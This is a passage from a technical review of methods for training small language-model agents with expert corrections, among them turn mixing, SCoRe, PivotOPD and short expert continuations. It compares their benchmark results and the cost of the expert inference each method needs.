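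Training on expert output of any kind made the largest difference. Before training, the 4B student submitted a patch for only 52% of tasks. GRPO raised this to only 53%, while the methods with an expert raised it to 97–99%. About 21% of the untrained student's submitted patches were correct, compared with 24% after training on demonstrations and 28% after turn mixing. These rates understate how much the student learned, because before training it probably submitted patches mainly for easier tasks. Even so, a large part of the jump from 11% to 23% must come from learning to finish the task and submit a patch.

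Li and colleagues also conclude that context length is the remaining bottleneck for turn mixing, because 57.5% of the attempts with no submission ran out of context. But only about ten attempts had no submission, so this conclusion depends on about six of them. The contrast with distillation, which they describe as prone to loops, depends on about three attempts out of seven. Some of the percentages can't be right as described. For demonstrations, 0.5% of unsubmitted attempts are reported to have no edit, which is less than one attempt out of 11.

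### How strong the baselines are

In the formula, turn mixing and demonstrations differ only in their states, but the training runs differed in other ways. The expert attempted all 2,338 training tasks, and Li and colleagues kept the 684 attempts that passed the tests, about 29%. Turn mixing could learn from up to 2,560 attempts because it didn't require them to pass, so its advantage may come partly from more varied data. The learning rates also differed. A run in which the expert takes every turn in all five rounds, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the student's states contribute, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

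Other teams have scored much higher by training on demonstrations. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning brought Qwen3-8B, the same starting model, to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The score rose with each of four passes over the data, and the context could hold 128,000 tokens, twice Li and colleagues' limit. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists two other agents trained only on demonstrations, an 8B model at 31.7% and a 7B model at 52.7%. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists a 4B Qwen3 agent that scored 27.6% after fine-tuning on demonstrations, about the same as turn mixing, and 33.4% after reinforcement learning was added. The paper's own 4B agent, trained with both methods, scored 38.9%.

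These agents learned from different data and ran in different programs, so their scores don't show whether turn mixing would improve them. With Qwen3-8B, SWE-Lego's demonstration-trained student scored about 19 points higher than Li and colleagues', a difference three times as large as the gain from turn mixing over demonstrations in Li and colleagues' experiment. The effect of corrections on a student that starts out as strong as SWE-Lego's is unknown.

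The reinforcement learning baseline is weaker still. Li and colleagues trained it on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty that had been selected for *SkyRL-v0*, a system by Cao, Hegde and colleagues for training agents on long tasks. Training made three passes over the tasks, with eight attempts per task in each pass, or about 7,000 attempts. Neither student gained more than half a point, whereas Cao and colleagues had raised Qwen3-8B from 3.6% to 9.4% with about 300 tasks.

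*ProRL Agent* (2026) reports much larger gains with the same two starting models and the same 293 tasks. The 4B model rose from 14.8% to 21.2% and the 8B model from 9.6% to 18.0%. The training algorithm, DAPO, replaces tasks on which all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, so that every batch contains a useful signal. The researchers had 32 H100 GPUs, compared with Li and colleagues' four A100s, and they let the 8B model write out its reasoning at length during training. These differences make the scores hard to compare, but the small training set evidently doesn't explain why GRPO failed.

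With more tasks, reinforcement learning may match turn mixing. In *AgentWorld*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on 2,338 SWE-Gym tasks with the same 4B model and kept 100 for testing. The score on those 100 tasks rose from 5% to 16%, while turn mixing reached 17% on a holdout of the same size. The agent program was different and the held-out tasks may have been too, so the one-point difference is not meaningful. GRPO, however, needed no expert. The evidence that expert labels beat outcome rewards on this kind of task is therefore much weaker than the gap of almost 16 points in Li and colleagues' 4B comparison suggests.

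### The cost of labelling every turn

Li and colleagues name the amount of inference the expert requires as a limitation but don't report it. Their appendix gives the batch sizes and the number of GPUs, but not the GPU hours or the number of tokens the expert read or wrote. The comparisons over training match the methods by number of samples, but the expert work per sample varies greatly between methods. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* does measure the expert's inference, though for other tasks.

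For the demonstrations, the expert wrote every turn of 2,338 attempts, most of which the test filter then rejected. For turn mixing, it wrote an action at every turn of 2,560 attempts. If the attempts were about equally long, labelling every turn for a single student took only roughly 9% more writing than collecting demonstrations and discarding the failures.

The same 684 demonstrations trained both the 4B and the 8B student, but turn mixing needs new labels for each student after the first round. So for the two students together, the expert wrote about twice as much for turn mixing as for the demonstrations. The expert also has to write the labels in five rounds, with training in between, but can write all the demonstrations at once.

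Distillation takes far less compute than turn mixing, because the expert reads the same number of attempts but writes nothing. If an attempt has 40 turns and the expert writes 300 tokens at each, turn mixing requires the expert to write about 31 million tokens per student. The student scores a little under four points higher than with distillation, and part of that gain may be chance. Many of the expert's tokens probably teach the student little, because the expert writes an action even where the student would have chosen the same one.

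## Correcting only the decisive mistake

An expert that labels every turn repeats sound actions that the student would have chosen anyway, and it can waste effort on the turns after a fatal error. LEAP's expert already leaves WebShop turns alone unless they are clearly wrong. SCoRe and PivotOPD go further and have the expert search each attempt for the turn where it went wrong. Searching for that turn makes sense only if one turn matters much more than the others and the expert can find it.

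### How much depends on one turn

He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, measured the effect of single turns in ALFWorld. There, a program that reads the full state of the game can compute $L(s)$, the smallest number of turns needed to finish the task from state $s$. If the task can no longer be finished, $L(s)$ is infinite. The student's action at turn $t$ is a pivotal mistake if

$$L(s_{t+1}) > L(s_t)$$

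For example, a student that has to heat an egg makes a pivotal mistake if it picks up a tomato, because it now has to put the tomato down first.

Three Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters failed 262 of 420 attempts, and 155 of those failures (59%) contained a pivotal mistake. Attempts could last up to 30 turns, and the first pivotal mistake came at a median of turn 8 to 12, depending on the model. The models then continued for another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering. He and colleagues replayed the 8B model's 72 failures that contained a pivotal mistake, changing one thing at a time.

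| Change in the replay | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 3.8–13.0% |
| Student chooses again at the pivotal turn | 6.9% | 2.4–12.2% |
| Best action forced at one later turn | 17.2% | 8.3–27.5% |
| Best action forced at the pivotal turn | 59.0% | 48.3–69.8% |
| Mistake kept, best action forced at the next two turns | 58.3% | 47.6–69.1% |

Letting the student choose again at the pivotal turn doesn't help, because it gives the mistaken action a median probability of 0.999 and so nearly always repeats it. One good action at that turn helps far more than one at a later turn. But two good actions right after the mistake help as much as one at the pivotal turn, so most of these mistakes can still be repaired.

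A real expert would probably do less well than the program, which has the location of every object. A forced action can therefore also lead the student to something it hadn't found. The models' input also included only the last five turns of their history, which may explain some of the wasted turns.

The remaining 41% of failures contained no pivotal mistake, because an agent can waste time without making the task longer. The yamllint student's 29 turns of reading would not count as a pivotal mistake, since rereading a file doesn't lengthen the shortest repair. On-policy distillation, with a better-informed copy of the 8B student as the expert, mainly reduced failures without a pivotal mistake. The overall failure rate fell from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%.

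### SCoRe: one corrected turn at a time

SCoRe (Student-Centered One-step Reinforcement) relies on a larger expert model to find the error. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on mathematics problems that the student solves with Python and on questions that require web searches. The expert was Qwen2.5-72B. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and at ICML in 2026.

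1. The student first trains on expert demonstrations for about 20% of the training tasks.
2. It attempts new tasks alone. The expert reads each complete attempt together with the correct answer. If the student's answer is wrong, the expert names the first faulty turn and explains the error.
3. The expert rewrites that turn, and the student continues from there.
4. If the student fails again, the expert corrects another turn, up to five times.
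5. Attempts that reach the right answer become training data.

In one geometry problem, a triangle has two equal sides and a base angle of 22.5°. The student gives the other base angle as 135°, which is the angle between the equal sides, instead of 22.5°. The expert rewrites that turn, and the student solves the rest of the problem correctly.

The corrected turn replaces the faulty one, so the training example shows the student how to avoid the mistake but not how to recover after making it. Most of the remaining turns are the student's own, and they count toward the loss. Lauffer and colleagues found that including the student's turns in the loss was harmful in software repair, but their expert left the student's bad turns in place.

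Lyu and colleagues also claim that SCoRe makes total error grow linearly with task length. They assume that the student's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, and conclude that its extra cost over $H$ turns is at most $H\varepsilon$. DAgger's bound also includes the factor $u$, the cost of recovering from a mistake. SCoRe's bound omits this factor because it counts every wrong turn as a cost of 1, whatever the consequences. The training data contains no states that follow a known mistake, so there is little reason to expect the assumption to hold in those states.

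A second stage trains the student with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The student starts from the turns before its original error instead of from the beginning, which makes the attempts shorter and the training signal less noisy. A correct final answer earns the full reward. Otherwise, the student gets 0.5 for reproducing the expert's correction, 0.1 for a different well-formed turn, and nothing for repeating its mistake. A tenth of the data comes from tasks that the student still failed after five corrections.

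The table gives average scores on eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, including HotpotQA, for the first three students. The last student's scores are averages over four benchmarks that require longer web searches.

| Student | Demonstrations | Demonstrations, then best ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrections | Corrections, then SCoRe's reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
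| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.3 | 43.4 | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0 | 49.2 | 46.1 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 45.6 | 40.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 8B (web search) | 22.8 | 25.8 | 25.4 | 30.5 |

The expert scored 51.1 on the eight benchmarks and 27.3 on the web-search ones, so two of the students outscored it. But corrections alone added only 2.6 to 3.7 points to the scores from demonstrations, and more than half of each student's total gain came from reinforcement learning. Doubling the number of corrected attempts from 5,000 to 10,000 had no clear further benefit.

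The gain varied by benchmark. For the 7B student, corrections raised the score on Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, from 63.6 to 69.8, but raised the MATH500 score only from 72.8 to 73.4. Reinforcement learning then raised MATH500 to 82.0 and AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 38.0. Starting each attempt from the beginning instead of just before the error lowered the 7B student's average from 52.3 to 48.4, and removing the rewards for the corrected turn lowered it to 49.7. About two-thirds of the second drop came from the 60 AIME problems, so that drop is less certain.

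### PivotOPD: avoiding mistakes and recovering from them

PivotOPD keeps the mistake in the history and teaches the student how to continue from it. The expert reads an attempt and its outcome, picks up to five turns that may have gone wrong, and names a better action for each. If this action differs from the student's, the method treats the turn as pivotal. The expert then sees what the student saw just after the mistake and names a recovery action, and may do this for several turns in a row.

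The expert only names actions. A frozen copy of the student gets the action as a hint and supplies the reasoning for it, so the training text stays in the student's own style, which Ishmam and Marino also found helpful. Let $\pi_{\bar\theta}$ be this copy, $h(a^*)$ the hint that names action $a^*$, $c$ the context at the pivotal turn and $\tilde c$ the context at a recovery turn. The two losses are

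$$\text{prevention: } D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid c,h(a^*))\big)$$

$$\text{recovery: } D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid \tilde c,h(a^*))\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde c)\big)$$

PivotOPD adds two losses, one for prevention and one for recovery, to ordinary reinforcement learning from the outcome. The prevention loss uses reverse KL on what the student wrote. The recovery loss uses forward KL on what the hinted copy writes, because the student rarely takes the recovery action and reverse KL would hardly reinforce it.

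The 1.7B student had a 30B expert and the 8B student a 122B expert. Each score below is an average over three runs.

| Student and method | ALFWorld | WebShop purchases | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 42.7% | 57.0% | 37.7% |
| 1.7B, best of the 13 baselines | 68.2% | 68.0% | 38.6% |
| 1.7B, PivotOPD | 73.7% | 76.6% | 44.5% |
| 8B, GRPO | 35.3% | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| 8B, best of the 13 baselines | 90.8% | 79.7% | 45.6% |
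| 8B, PivotOPD | 93.0% | 81.9% | 47.4% |

A more direct test of recovery restarted the 72 games just after the pivotal mistake and had the 8B models play on from there. The untrained model finished 8.3% of the replays, compared with 20.3% after ordinary on-policy distillation, 45.8% after PivotOPD with prevention only, and 72.7% after the full method. This is unusually clear evidence that training on corrections can teach a student to recover from mistakes, as opposed to making fewer of them.

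PivotOPD also raised a Nemotron model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for on-policy distillation. However, the expert corrected only the student's final action in each failed attempt it examined, with no recovery turns. The result therefore doesn't show whether finding early mistakes helps in software repair.

He and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time with the 1.7B student on ALFWorld.

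| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73.7% |
| Prevention only | 72.5% |
| General prompt to reflect instead of a named action | 71.9% |
| Recovery only | 64.7% |
| Recovery with reverse KL | 64.5% |
| Hints at random turns | 62.6% |

Recovery training raises the average score by only 1.2 points here, but the version without it also gave prevention a hundred times more weight than the full method does. The full method did 15 points better than prevention alone on tasks with two objects and about 15 points worse on tasks where the student has to examine an object under a lamp. In WebShop, training on one recovery turn raised the best validation score by 21.5 points, but using three recovery turns instead of one lowered the final score by 7.8%.

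### Whether the expert finds the right turn

He and colleagues checked their experts against the ALFWorld program. In failed attempts with a pivotal mistake, the 30B expert flagged a turn within one turn of the first such mistake 71.1% of the time, and the 122B expert did so 84.4% of the time. Flagging the same number of turns at random would have succeeded 33.6% and 28.1% of the time, respectively. The test is lenient because an expert can flag up to five turns and needs only one hit. In a 30-turn attempt, those random rates correspond to three or four flagged turns, and they don't report how many of the flagged turns were real mistakes.

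Naming the exact turn is much harder. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), language models searched the logs of several cooperating agents for the decisive step and found it about 4% to 26% of the time, depending on the method and data. These were older models, so current ones may do better. The tested models located the step more accurately when they read the log piece by piece than all at once, because picking out one step in a long history is difficult. SCoRe and PivotOPD give the expert the whole attempt at once.

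It is also easy to mistake a late turn for the decisive one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding attempts in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), later steps can look worse than the decisive one because they inherit its error.

There may also be no single right answer about which mistake was decisive. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest error that ultimately causes the failure. This may not be the agent's first error, because an agent can repair some of its mistakes. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in its test data have several acceptable answers.

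Lyu and colleagues don't report how often SCoRe's expert correctly identifies the turn with the decisive mistake. The expert's task is easier in some ways, because the attempts are short (at most eight turns in reinforcement learning and testing) and it sees the correct answer. But the answer can mislead it. In one example, the question is which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned. The student finds that members of Deep Purple won an Ivor Novello Award and gives that as its answer. The reference answer is "Rock and Roll Hall of Fame", so the expert replaces the turn with a search for the band's induction. Nothing in the student's history suggested that search. Choudhury and Sodhi tried to avoid this problem in LEAP.

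SCoRe keeps a correction only if the student then solves the task. This removes many bad corrections, but it doesn't prove that the expert chose the right turn, because the student also retries every later turn. In He and colleagues' replays, 8% of the failed attempts succeeded when retried with the mistake still in place. If the expert corrects a turn after the real mistake, that mistake stays in the history, and reinforcement learning then starts from a flawed state.

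PivotOPD has no such check, so a bad suggestion from the expert becomes a training target. A false alarm does less harm, since prevention has a very small weight and the expert's next action may still be useful. In the search tasks, nearly every turn the expert picks counts as pivotal, because two search queries rarely match word for word.

SCoRe has no control with randomly chosen turns. PivotOPD has one, which He and colleagues describe as placing the same hints at random turns, and it scored 11 points lower than the full method. If the hints still named the actions meant for the original turns, many would have been useless, such as a hint to take an egg from the table when the student is standing at the fridge. A fairer control would ask the expert for the best action at each random turn. The student in PivotOPD's control still scored 20 points higher than with GRPO, so part of the method's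 gain doesn't seem to depend on finding the right turn. Lauffer and colleagues' random handovers also improved their students, but no one has tested whether searching for the mistake would have improved them more.

### How much expert work this saves

Neither method's developers measured whether it reduced expert calls. With SCoRe, most tasks that needed help needed only one correction, and these took an average of 811 expert tokens in mathematics and 1,260 in search, including what the expert read. Tasks that needed two corrections took 1,275 and 2,046. Lyu and colleagues give no comparable token count for demonstrations. As *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* points out, they also don't compare the methods' performance with equal use of the expert.

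In PivotOPD, the student's extra computation adds 12% to the time of each training step on ALFWorld with one recovery turn, and 94% with two, the number that works best there. Most of the increase comes from replaying the game to reach the second turn. These figures exclude the expert's search for pivotal mistakes, which covers all 128 attempts in each of 160 training steps, or about 20,000 attempts. LEAP's first round on the same game required roughly 1,000. A simpler way to reduce the expert's computation would be to query it only on failed attempts. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* saved 30–42% of expert inference this way.

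Finding one mistake also requires reading the whole attempt. Suppose an attempt has 50 turns of 1,000 tokens, a corrected turn takes 300 tokens to write, and a written token costs five times as much as a read one. If the expert corrects every turn in a single response, as in LEAP, this costs as much as reading 125,000 tokens. Correcting only one turn costs as much as reading 51,500, which is 59% less, but it produces one-fiftieth as many corrections. Each correction therefore costs about 20 times as much, so the student must learn as much from the decisive turn as from 20 average ones to justify the cost.

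## How much expert inference to buy: short continuations

Once an expert model has read a student model's history, a few more turns cost comparatively little. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, published in July 2026 and revised in November, tests a training method based on this. A student trained on demonstrations attempts a task, and the expert takes over at a random turn, acts for a few turns and stops. The student then trains on all of the expert's turns, and nobody checks whether the attempt would have succeeded. The researchers compared this method with collecting more demonstrations and with having the expert finish each attempt.

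### Inference bought and tokens kept

The researchers track two costs. The inference cost $C_{\text{i}}$ covers everything the expert does, including output that is later filtered out. The training cost $C_{\text{tr}}$ counts only the expert tokens that stay in the dataset, which the student trains on in every pass. If an expert writes 6,000 tokens in each of ten continuations and the tests reject seven of them, the expert generates 60,000 output tokens, but only 18,000 stay in the dataset. Li and colleagues matched methods by number of training examples, which hides this difference.

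Which cost matters more depends on the team. A group with its own GPU cluster may train almost for free but pay for every call to a commercial expert.

All the methods in the comparison follow the same procedure with different settings.

1. Train a first student on expert demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt each training task a fixed number of times.
3. Choose a handover turn in each attempt. A filter may reject the attempt at this point, before the expert has done any work.
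4. Restore the task to its condition just before that turn, and let the expert act for at most $K_{\text{i}}$ turns. Add the cost of all these turns to $C_{\text{i}}$.
5. If a second filter accepts the result, keep the first $K_{\text{tr}}$ expert turns and add their tokens to $C_{\text{tr}}$.
6. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the demonstrations and the continuations together.

| Method | Attempts the expert continues | Expert turns bought | Continuations kept |
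|---|---|---|---|
| Short continuations | All | At most 1 to 5 | All |
| Full continuations | All | To the end | All |
| Success filter | All | To the end | Successful ones |
| Failures only | Those the student failed | To the end | Successful ones |

The success filter is close to on-policy expert corrections, in which the expert also finishes the student's attempt.

### When the expert takes over

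Lauffer and colleagues draw the handover turn from a fixed range in advance, so every student turn is equally likely to be the handover, and long attempts produce more corrections than short ones. If half the tasks take the student 2 turns, half take 100, and the range covers all 100 turns, about 98% of the corrections come from the long tasks.

In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, the student finishes its attempt, and the program then picks one of its turns at random for the handover to the expert. Each attempt gives one handover, so the corrections keep the original proportions of the training tasks, with half coming from each of the two kinds. This also prevents a student that loops for 80 turns from taking up most of the expert's time. However, some attempts are long because the student needs help, and equal weighting gives those attempts less attention. The researchers reply that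 a team that wants more supervision on long tasks should choose those tasks more often, rather than get it indirectly through the handover rule.

Restoring an earlier state means saving or replaying the environment, which takes time. The researchers describe a way to avoid some of this work. Before the attempt, the program draws a tentative handover turn between 1 and an upper limit $T_0$. If the student is still working at that turn, the expert takes over on the spot. If the student has already finished after $T$ turns, the program draws again from those $T$ turns and restores the state. The chance of a handover at any particular turn $t$ is then

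$$\Pr(t'=t)=\frac{1}{T_0}+\frac{T_0-T}{T_0}\cdot\frac{1}{T}=\frac{1}{T}$$

which is the same as choosing from the completed attempt. If all attempts run to the limit, the program never has to restore a state, and the student takes only about half as many turns. If most attempts end well before the limit, there is little saving.

### The price of a turn

Commercial providers charge separately for new input, for input they have recently processed and cached, and for output. The price of a continuation of $k$ turns is

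$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(p_{\text{in}}F_j+p_{\text{cache}}H_j+p_{\text{out}}O_j\big)$$

where $F_j$, $H_j$ and $O_j$ are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens at the expert's $j$-th turn, and each $p$ is the price per token.

Suppose fresh input tokens cost $1 per million, cached ones $0.10 and output tokens $5; these prices are illustrative. The student has produced a history of 20,000 tokens, the expert writes 500 tokens per turn, and each reply from the environment adds 1,000. The expert's first turn costs 2 cents for reading and 0.25 cents for writing, or about 2.3 cents. At the second turn, the 20,000 tokens are cached and cost 0.2 cents. The expert's previous 500 tokens and the 1,000-token reply are fresh input and cost 0.15 cents, and writing costs another 0.25 cents, which brings the turn to 0.6 cents. The third turn also costs about 0.6 cents, so all three cost about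 3.5 cents.

Suppose a task takes 20 turns, starts from a 2,000-token prompt, and adds 1,500 tokens per turn. After 12 student turns, the history is 20,000 tokens long and eight turns remain for the expert. A budget of about 7 cents can then buy any of the following.

| Purchase | Price of each | Number bought | Student states covered | Expert turns in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 2.3 cents | 3 | 3 | 3 |
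| Three turns | 3.5 cents | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All eight remaining turns | 6.8 cents | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Longer continuations give more expert turns for the money, but a smaller share of those turns respond directly to something the student did. The share falls from 100% in the first row to 1/3 in the second and 1/8 in the third.

A complete demonstration of the same task would cost about 11 cents, or 0.55 cents per turn. A single correction therefore costs about four times as much as a demonstrated action, compared with about 25 times in the earlier estimate, which counted only reading. Including the cost of writing makes interaction look better under Li and Zhang's condition, which allowed a ratio of up to 17 for a 50-turn task with repairable mistakes.

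These figures depend heavily on caching. If every turn's input were billed at full price, three consecutive turns would cost 7.2 cents, slightly more than three single turns from different states, so there would be no discount for continuing. The discount also depends on the length of the history. With 2,000 tokens of history instead of 20,000, the first turn costs 0.45 cents and the second 0.42, so stopping after one turn wastes little. The reported savings are approximate because the researchers estimated cache rates for their cost comparisons.

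### Results on three benchmarks

| | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | Terminal-Bench-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-8B |
| Expert | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.6 |
| Training data | 1,000 questions | 32 games | Up to 15,209 demonstrations |
| Limit on an attempt | 5 turns | 50 turns | Time limit for each task |
| Test set | About 7,400 questions | 134 games | 70 command-line tasks, three attempts each |
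| Lead over the best demonstration-only student | +0.50 points | +1.12 points | +5.43 points |

On HotpotQA, training a student with short continuations cost 20% less in expert inference than training the best student that used only demonstrations. Its accuracy was half a point higher, a difference of about 37 questions, so the two students were similarly accurate in practice. The saving is probably modest because an attempt has at most five turns and a demonstration is already short.

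Scores on 3,000 development questions show the same pattern. One demonstration per question gave 52.1%, and four gave 53.9% (95% interval 52.2 to 55.7). One demonstration plus three single-turn continuations per question gave 54.5% (52.8 to 56.3). The last two intervals mostly overlap.

The choice of which saved checkpoint of the student to keep mattered more than the choice between corrections and extra demonstrations. The student's loss on held-out demonstrations was usually lowest after one pass over the data, but its success rate kept rising for several more. For every method, the researchers chose the checkpoint by having the student attempt development tasks. Choosing it by loss would have lowered the demonstration-only scores by 2.1 to 6.7 points. A study that stopped training at the lowest loss could therefore report a large gain from corrections when most of that gain came from a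 poorly chosen baseline checkpoint.

The ALFWorld lead of 1.12 points amounts to about one and a half games, and its interval includes zero. In the July version, with a different student and 64 to 256 training games, short continuations consistently beat demonstrations at similar cost. The revised result neither confirms nor rules out a small advantage.

The lead is clearest on Terminal-Bench-Dev, from the OpenThoughts-Agent project. This table gives training data as a percentage of the 15,209 demonstrations, counting each continuation as one example.

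| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| 10% demonstrations | 11.4% |
| 25% demonstrations | 10.2% |
| 50% demonstrations | 11.1% |
| 75% demonstrations | 13.6% |
| 100% demonstrations | 13.2% |
| 100% demonstrations, then reinforcement learning on 760 tasks | 16.7% |
| 5% demonstrations, 5% one-turn continuations | 11.3% |
| 5% demonstrations, 5% three-turn continuations | 19.1% |
| 2% demonstrations, 2% three-turn continuations | 16.1% |
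| 2% demonstrations, 2% full continuations | 18.0% |
| 10% three-turn continuations only | 14.7% |
| 10% full continuations only | 16.7% |

The best student was trained on three-turn continuations. It scored 5.43 points higher than the best student trained only on demonstrations, at 83% lower expert cost. It also outscored the student trained on all the demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

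The 83% saving looks large partly because extra demonstrations raised scores so little in this experiment. The best demonstration-only student trained on 75% of the corpus and scored only about two points higher than the one trained on 10%. The 10% student produced the openings for the continuations, so most of the saving comes from not buying the other demonstrations. For a team with a small budget, comparing the corrected student with the 10% student is more useful. The corrected student costs somewhat more and scores almost eight points higher.

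If the 210 attempts per student are treated as independent, the 5.43-point lead has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Comparing the students task by task should make the estimate more precise, but repeated attempts at the same task add less information than new tasks. The demonstration-only scores rose and fell by a point or two as the corpus grew, which suggests that differences of that size are noise.

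### How many turns to buy

On the command-line tasks, three-turn expert continuations gave a score 7.76 points higher than one-turn continuations when the numbers of demonstrations and continuations were held fixed. The difference is a little over two standard errors. One-turn continuations did no better than demonstrations alone.

A training example shows what the extra turns may contribute. The task is to list a folder's files in reverse order, without the prefix `./`, and save the list to a file. The student looks at the folder, creates an output directory and writes a command. Its plan repeats the instruction to leave out the prefix, but the saved list contains `./file2.log`, `./file1.txt` and `./README`. GLM-4.6 takes over at the fourth turn, identifies the prefix in the output and runs a command that prints bare file names. It then checks the saved file and reports that the task is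 complete. The agent program asks for confirmation, which GLM-4.6 gives in its third turn.

With one expert turn, the student would see how to fix the command but not how to check the result and finish. The demonstration for this task uses the right command from the start, so it doesn't show how to fix this mistake.

Continuations longer than three turns may work even better on these tasks. In both comparisons with equal numbers of examples, full continuations scored about two percentage points higher than three-turn ones (18.0% vs. 16.1%, and 16.7% vs. 14.7%). These differences are too small to rank the two lengths, and full continuations require more expert inference, but the results don't suggest that longer continuations harm the student.

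The HotpotQA results don't show a clear best length either. In the July version, accuracy rose up to three turns and was lower with five. In the revision, the best development scores were 54.5%, 54.1%, 54.3% and 54.5% for limits of one, two, three and five turns, each with an interval of nearly ±2 points. A single turn is therefore the sensible choice for HotpotQA. A search question often needs only one better query or a final answer, and the student can learn the rest from demonstrations.

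In the July experiments on ALFWorld, five expert turns beat both one turn and full continuations for all three numbers of training games tested. Together, the benchmark results suggest using enough expert turns to complete a local repair. The researchers have no theory that predicts this number, so a team has to find it by trying a few lengths.

*Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026), which adds short expert continuations to on-policy distillation, offers a partial explanation. An expert generally becomes more certain of its next token as it gets further into its own continuation, so longer continuations give a steadier signal. But they also move away from the states the student would reach. In the paper's analysis, the tradeoff between these two effects gives a finite best length.

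Short continuations also work best alongside demonstrations. On the command-line tasks, an even mix of demonstrations and three-turn continuations scored 19.1%, compared with 14.7% for the same number of examples using only continuations. In the July version of the ALFWorld experiment, the best share of tasks to use for continuations was about 90%, 50% and 90% at three budgets. This lack of a pattern suggests that including both matters more than the exact share, which agrees with Lauffer and colleagues' early experiments.

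### What filters save

Let $\tau$ be a student attempt. The chance that a handover at turn $t$ of this attempt ends up in the dataset is

$$w_t(\tau)=\Pr(t'=t\mid\tau)\;\Phi_{\text{pre}}(\tau,t)\;\alpha(\tau,t)$$

where $\Phi_{\text{pre}}$ is 1 if the filter on the student's attempt accepts it and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the probability that the expert's continuation passes the second filter. Both filters change which states the student learns from, but only $\Phi_{\text{pre}}$ can save expert inference, because $\alpha$ applies after the expert has done its work.

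Suppose the expert succeeds 90% of the time from one state and 10% from another. A filter that keeps only successful continuations will keep nine times as many from the easier state, even if the expert spends the same number of tokens on each state. On average, the team pays for ten continuations from the harder state for each one it keeps. Some hard states are unrecoverable, but others may be where the student most needs advice.

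A success filter therefore reduces only the tokens the student trains on. It had no clear effect on accuracy in the comparison mentioned earlier. On the HotpotQA development questions, students trained on filtered data reached 54.2% to 54.4%, depending on how many expert turns the researchers kept, which is within the range for unfiltered short continuations. The filter requires the expert to finish the task, even if the student will train only on the expert's first turn. In the pricing example, checking the outcome raises the price of a three-turn correction from 3.5 to 6.8 cents, before counting any rejections.

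Querying the expert only on failed attempts reduces its work by the 30–42% mentioned earlier. The first HotpotQA student already answered about half of the development questions correctly, so the reduction could have been larger. One likely reason it wasn't is that failed attempts leave the expert more to do. The resulting students scored 53.3% to 54.3% on the development questions, so any loss of accuracy is small.

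However, this method can run out of data. In the July version, with 64 ALFWorld games, asking only about failures and keeping only successful continuations left no examples. A team could instead reduce expert inference by asking only about failures and stopping the expert after three turns, then keep every continuation. These experiments didn't test that combination, since their failure-only students all learned from continuations that the expert finished.

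### Computing time compared with distillation

Open-weight models require GPU time instead of API charges. On ALFWorld, the researchers compared short continuations with on-policy distillation, in which the expert scores the student's tokens. The student was Qwen3-0.6B, and the expert was an 8B model trained by reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same initial student and used 128 games.

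For short continuations, the first student attempted each game three times, and the expert continued each attempt for up to three turns. A fresh student then trained for eight passes on 128 demonstrations and 384 continuations. The whole process took 0.67 H100 GPU-hours. The full distillation run, with 12 passes over the games, took 9.9 GPU-hours, about 15 times as much. This ratio compares two fixed training schedules, not the time each method needs to reach the same score.

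Most of the gap comes from idle GPUs. Distillation needs new student attempts before every update, and the GPUs for the expert and for training are mostly idle while the student produces them. Short continuations require only one round of collection, which can run many games in parallel. The ratio falls to 2.1 when measured in arithmetic operations instead of GPU time. Short continuations use about as many operations as six passes of distillation, but only about as much GPU time as one pass. A better-organised distillation program could therefore close much of the gap in GPU time.

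The continuation student reached 82.7% on games similar to the training games and 77.2% on the less familiar ones. The first student had scored 69.8% and 71.5%, and the expert 90.4% and 87.1%. But the first student had trained on only 64 demonstrations, so some of the improvement comes from the other 64.

The expert accounted for only about 28% of the 0.67 hours, and training the student took half. Reading also made up most of the expert's work on the continuations, with student histories accounting for 1.61 million of the 2.06 million tokens it processed for them.

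### Computing time compared with reinforcement learning

On HotpotQA, the researchers measured how long reinforcement learning takes to match a student trained with single-turn continuations. Both started from a student that answered about 46% of the development questions correctly. Training on continuations raised this to 50.4% and took 22 minutes on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Of that time, the student's 3,000 attempts took 4.5 minutes and supervised fine-tuning took 15. The expert's 3,000 turns cost 67 cents, which the researchers counted as two minutes by assuming the machine rents for $20 an hour.

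At that price, an expert turn costs about 0.02 cents, a hundredth of what it costs in the example with 20,000 tokens of history. Saving expert inference hardly matters when histories are short and the expert is cheap.

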